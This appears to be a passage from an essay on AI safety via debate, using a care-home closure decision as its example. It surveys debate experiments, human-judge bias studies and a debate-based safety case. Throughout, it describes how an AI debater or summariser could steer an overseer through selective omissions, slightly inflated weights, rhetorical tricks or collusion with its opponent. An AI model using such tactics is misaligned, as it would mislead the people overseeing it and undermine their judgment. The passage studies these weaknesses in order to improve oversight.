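that is, if there is some statement x that no reply y can defeat. More rounds add more layers of "for some" and "for every". With enough rounds and perfect play, a judge with limited computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, the question might be how many prime numbers lie below a very large limit. One agent states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, so the opponent says which one, and the first agent divides that half again. Eventually they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

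*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Christiano's description of an image game with the same structure. In the version Irving and colleagues built as a website, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The players can describe the picture and draw rectangles on a blank background, and each can reveal one pixel per debate. One player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The other, who has to argue that the picture shows a dog, calls it a blade of grass. The first replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of a thin rectangle green. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which one of them reveals.

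One pixel is enough because the players rarely need to use it. If a player lies about a colour, the opponent can reveal the pixel and win, so leaving the pixel hidden amounts to accepting the claim. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully. But they note that the game works only if the players can't lie about what they reveal. Debating the result of a coin toss, for example, wouldn't be useful if the judge never got to see the coin.

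They also ran a small experiment that closely resembles selecting from true details. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could alter a pixel, but each could choose which ones to show. The judge had learned to read digits from randomly chosen pixels, so it had not learned to allow for pixels chosen to persuade it.

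With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. With six pixels chosen by the two opponents, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent, the figure that Irving and colleagues highlight. Part of this gain came from the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten. When the judge had to consider all ten, and any mistake counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was 74.4 per cent. With four pixels, the three figures were 48.2, 85.2 and 59.7 per cent. The opponents' pixels therefore gave better accuracy than random ones even when the judge had to consider all ten digits, by 15 points with six pixels and about 12 with four.

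The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank where an 8 would have a line, but the rules didn't allow it. A catalogue for the care home could cause the same problem if it listed the building's faults but had no entry for a grant to repair them.

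### Values that no pixel can settle

The overseer could use the prime-counting method on the care home. The side against closure claims that the reasons for closing sum to +11 and the reasons against to −15. Its opponent must say which figure is wrong, and the first side then breaks that figure into smaller sums. After a few steps they disagree about one detail, such as how much it matters that the larger home is an hour away by bus. The overseer checks some simple additions and reads only one detail in full, so the length of the file hardly matters. A file of 2,000 details would take about eleven steps.

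Irving and colleagues say this procedure works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it isn't clear whether it gives the right result in general. They also doubt whether it can handle concepts the judge doesn't understand or criteria people can't state precisely.

Even if the weights add up, the last step may not settle the dispute. The overseer can check that the bus takes an hour, but no further fact shows whether an hour's journey weighs −2 or −1.4. Suppose the side for closure claims that its opponent has overstated each of the seven reasons against by 0.6. None of these claims is obviously false, but together they raise the total from −4 to +0.2, which closes the home. An overseer who looks at only one of the seven will see a small disagreement on which reasonable people could take either side.

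Irving and colleagues describe a similar weakness in debates about random processes. A dishonest agent that describes a long simulation step by step can choose the random events so that each step is plausible when checked on its own but the final result is extremely unlikely. They left this problem open.

Debates that follow a single line of argument also suit proofs better than cases built on several independent reasons. A debater is supposed to win by finding a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. This is fair if every argument has to hold, as in a proof, but the case for keeping the home open would survive the loss of any one reason. Irving and colleagues suggest that agents combining many weak pieces of evidence should state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent has overstated it. They admit that people find such arguments hard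 to judge. An overseer who looked only for the most important single detail would choose the fire-safety failure, at +4, and close the home.

They also accepted that someone could trust debate on questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. A judge who starts with a mistaken moral intuition may reject the argument that should correct it. They proposed choosing a subject on which people's first answers tend to be biased and measuring whether two or three rounds of debate reduce the bias.

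Debate can still help with value judgments by narrowing the factual questions within them, such as whether frail residents would survive the move, to something the overseer can check. It helps much less with deciding how much each fact should count.

### What happens when people judge debates

The first studies with language models were encouraging. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues cite work by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) as evidence that debate can improve the verdicts of judges who lack expertise or information. Rahman and colleagues (2025) reported that debate also helps people assess controversial claims.

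Their own experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. In it, 369 people judged debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the full story and could interpret its facts but not invent any. Each opened with a set of facts that favoured its side, then made an accusation and a rebuttal. Participants earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

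The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. Some speeches contained logical fallacies or unnecessary jargon, some were longer, and some relied on the judge being swayed by whatever they had heard first. These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side, whether or not it was right, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show that any one technique worked by itself.

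The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of typical rhetoric, since the researchers kept only speeches that had already changed the verdict of at least one language model. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so part of their effect may have been a reasonable response to more evidence. However, the models followed fixed instructions and had not been trained to persuade these judges.

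Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as a large advantage for the first speaker. But they used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Either way, the average is about 52 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Irving and colleagues had suggested holding each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, which would separate the two explanations but give the judge twice as much to read.

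Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. This fits the idea that debates work best when they lead to something checkable. It doesn't show that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, because better judges may look for it anyway.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used models as judges. Two models took opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and the judge read the debate but not the source article. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four collections and scored the models with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, instead of accuracy. On the TruthfulQA collection, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at winning. The results were similar on two other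 collections and mostly flat on the fourth.

This suggests that a good overseer might cope with a very persuasive compressor. But the test was small, with only 20 questions per collection. The debaters also had not been trained against these judges, whereas a compressor rewarded for approval would learn what its overseer tends to believe.

Every experiment whose design is described here used a question with a known right answer. These experiments show how well judges find a culprit or a digit from selected evidence, but can't show whether opposed compressors would lead an overseer to the value judgment it would make with the full context.

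The gap also matters for how companies might justify relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI system that could sabotage research inside an AI company. The argument that it won't rests on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. Such honesty would help against false research results. To cover steering, an argument of the same form would need a stronger second claim, that debate also removes the advantage of leaving things out. The care home example shows that this claim can fail even when both sides play as well as the message limit allows.

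### Opponents with the same blind spots

An opponent can correct only the omissions it notices. Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. He thought this was clearest when an attacker drafts many messages and sends the one most likely to work, because an equally capable defender can make the same prediction about its effect.

Dai pressed Christiano on moral and philosophical arguments, where a manipulative message may look exactly like an ordinary contribution to a conversation. Christiano acknowledged that a defender who sees only the message that was sent can tell that it favours a certain conclusion, but not whether the attacker picked it for that reason or the conclusion is right. He expected the defender to notice after several messages that the errors kept pointing the same way.

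A rival compressor has an advantage over this defender because it reads the same file and can see what the other side left out. But it still has to convince the overseer within its own message limit. Telling the overseer that the other side omitted the residents' frailty takes as much space as reporting the frailty.

The two sides also need to be about equally capable. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same trained model for both. They didn't know how hard the honest side's job would be, and their original theory assumed that the honest side could carry out an impractically long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest side needs a manageable number of steps even if its opponent uses vastly more. In 2025 the same three researchers published prover-estimator debate, which, according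 to its title, is a way to avoid obfuscation (cited in *Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026). These protocols deal with an agent that is wrong about something, whereas everything a steering compressor says may be true.

Using the same model for both sides makes them equally capable but also gives them the same blind spots. If the model fails to identify the ambulance service as important, neither summary will include it.

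Engels and colleagues note that advanced agents might also work together to deceive the judge, but they leave this problem aside. Making the debate a contest that only one side can win gives each side a reason not to cooperate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for apparent honesty but thought this would make matters worse, since the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

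Compressors with opposite aims may both gain from leaving out the same option. Suppose the care home could stay open with half its beds. A compressor that aims for closure won't mention this, and one that aims to keep the whole home open may not either, because each would risk losing the verdict it wants. Agents that choose their own answers, as in the original debate game, could propose keeping half the beds, but compressors with fixed and opposite aims would leave the overseer to think of it.
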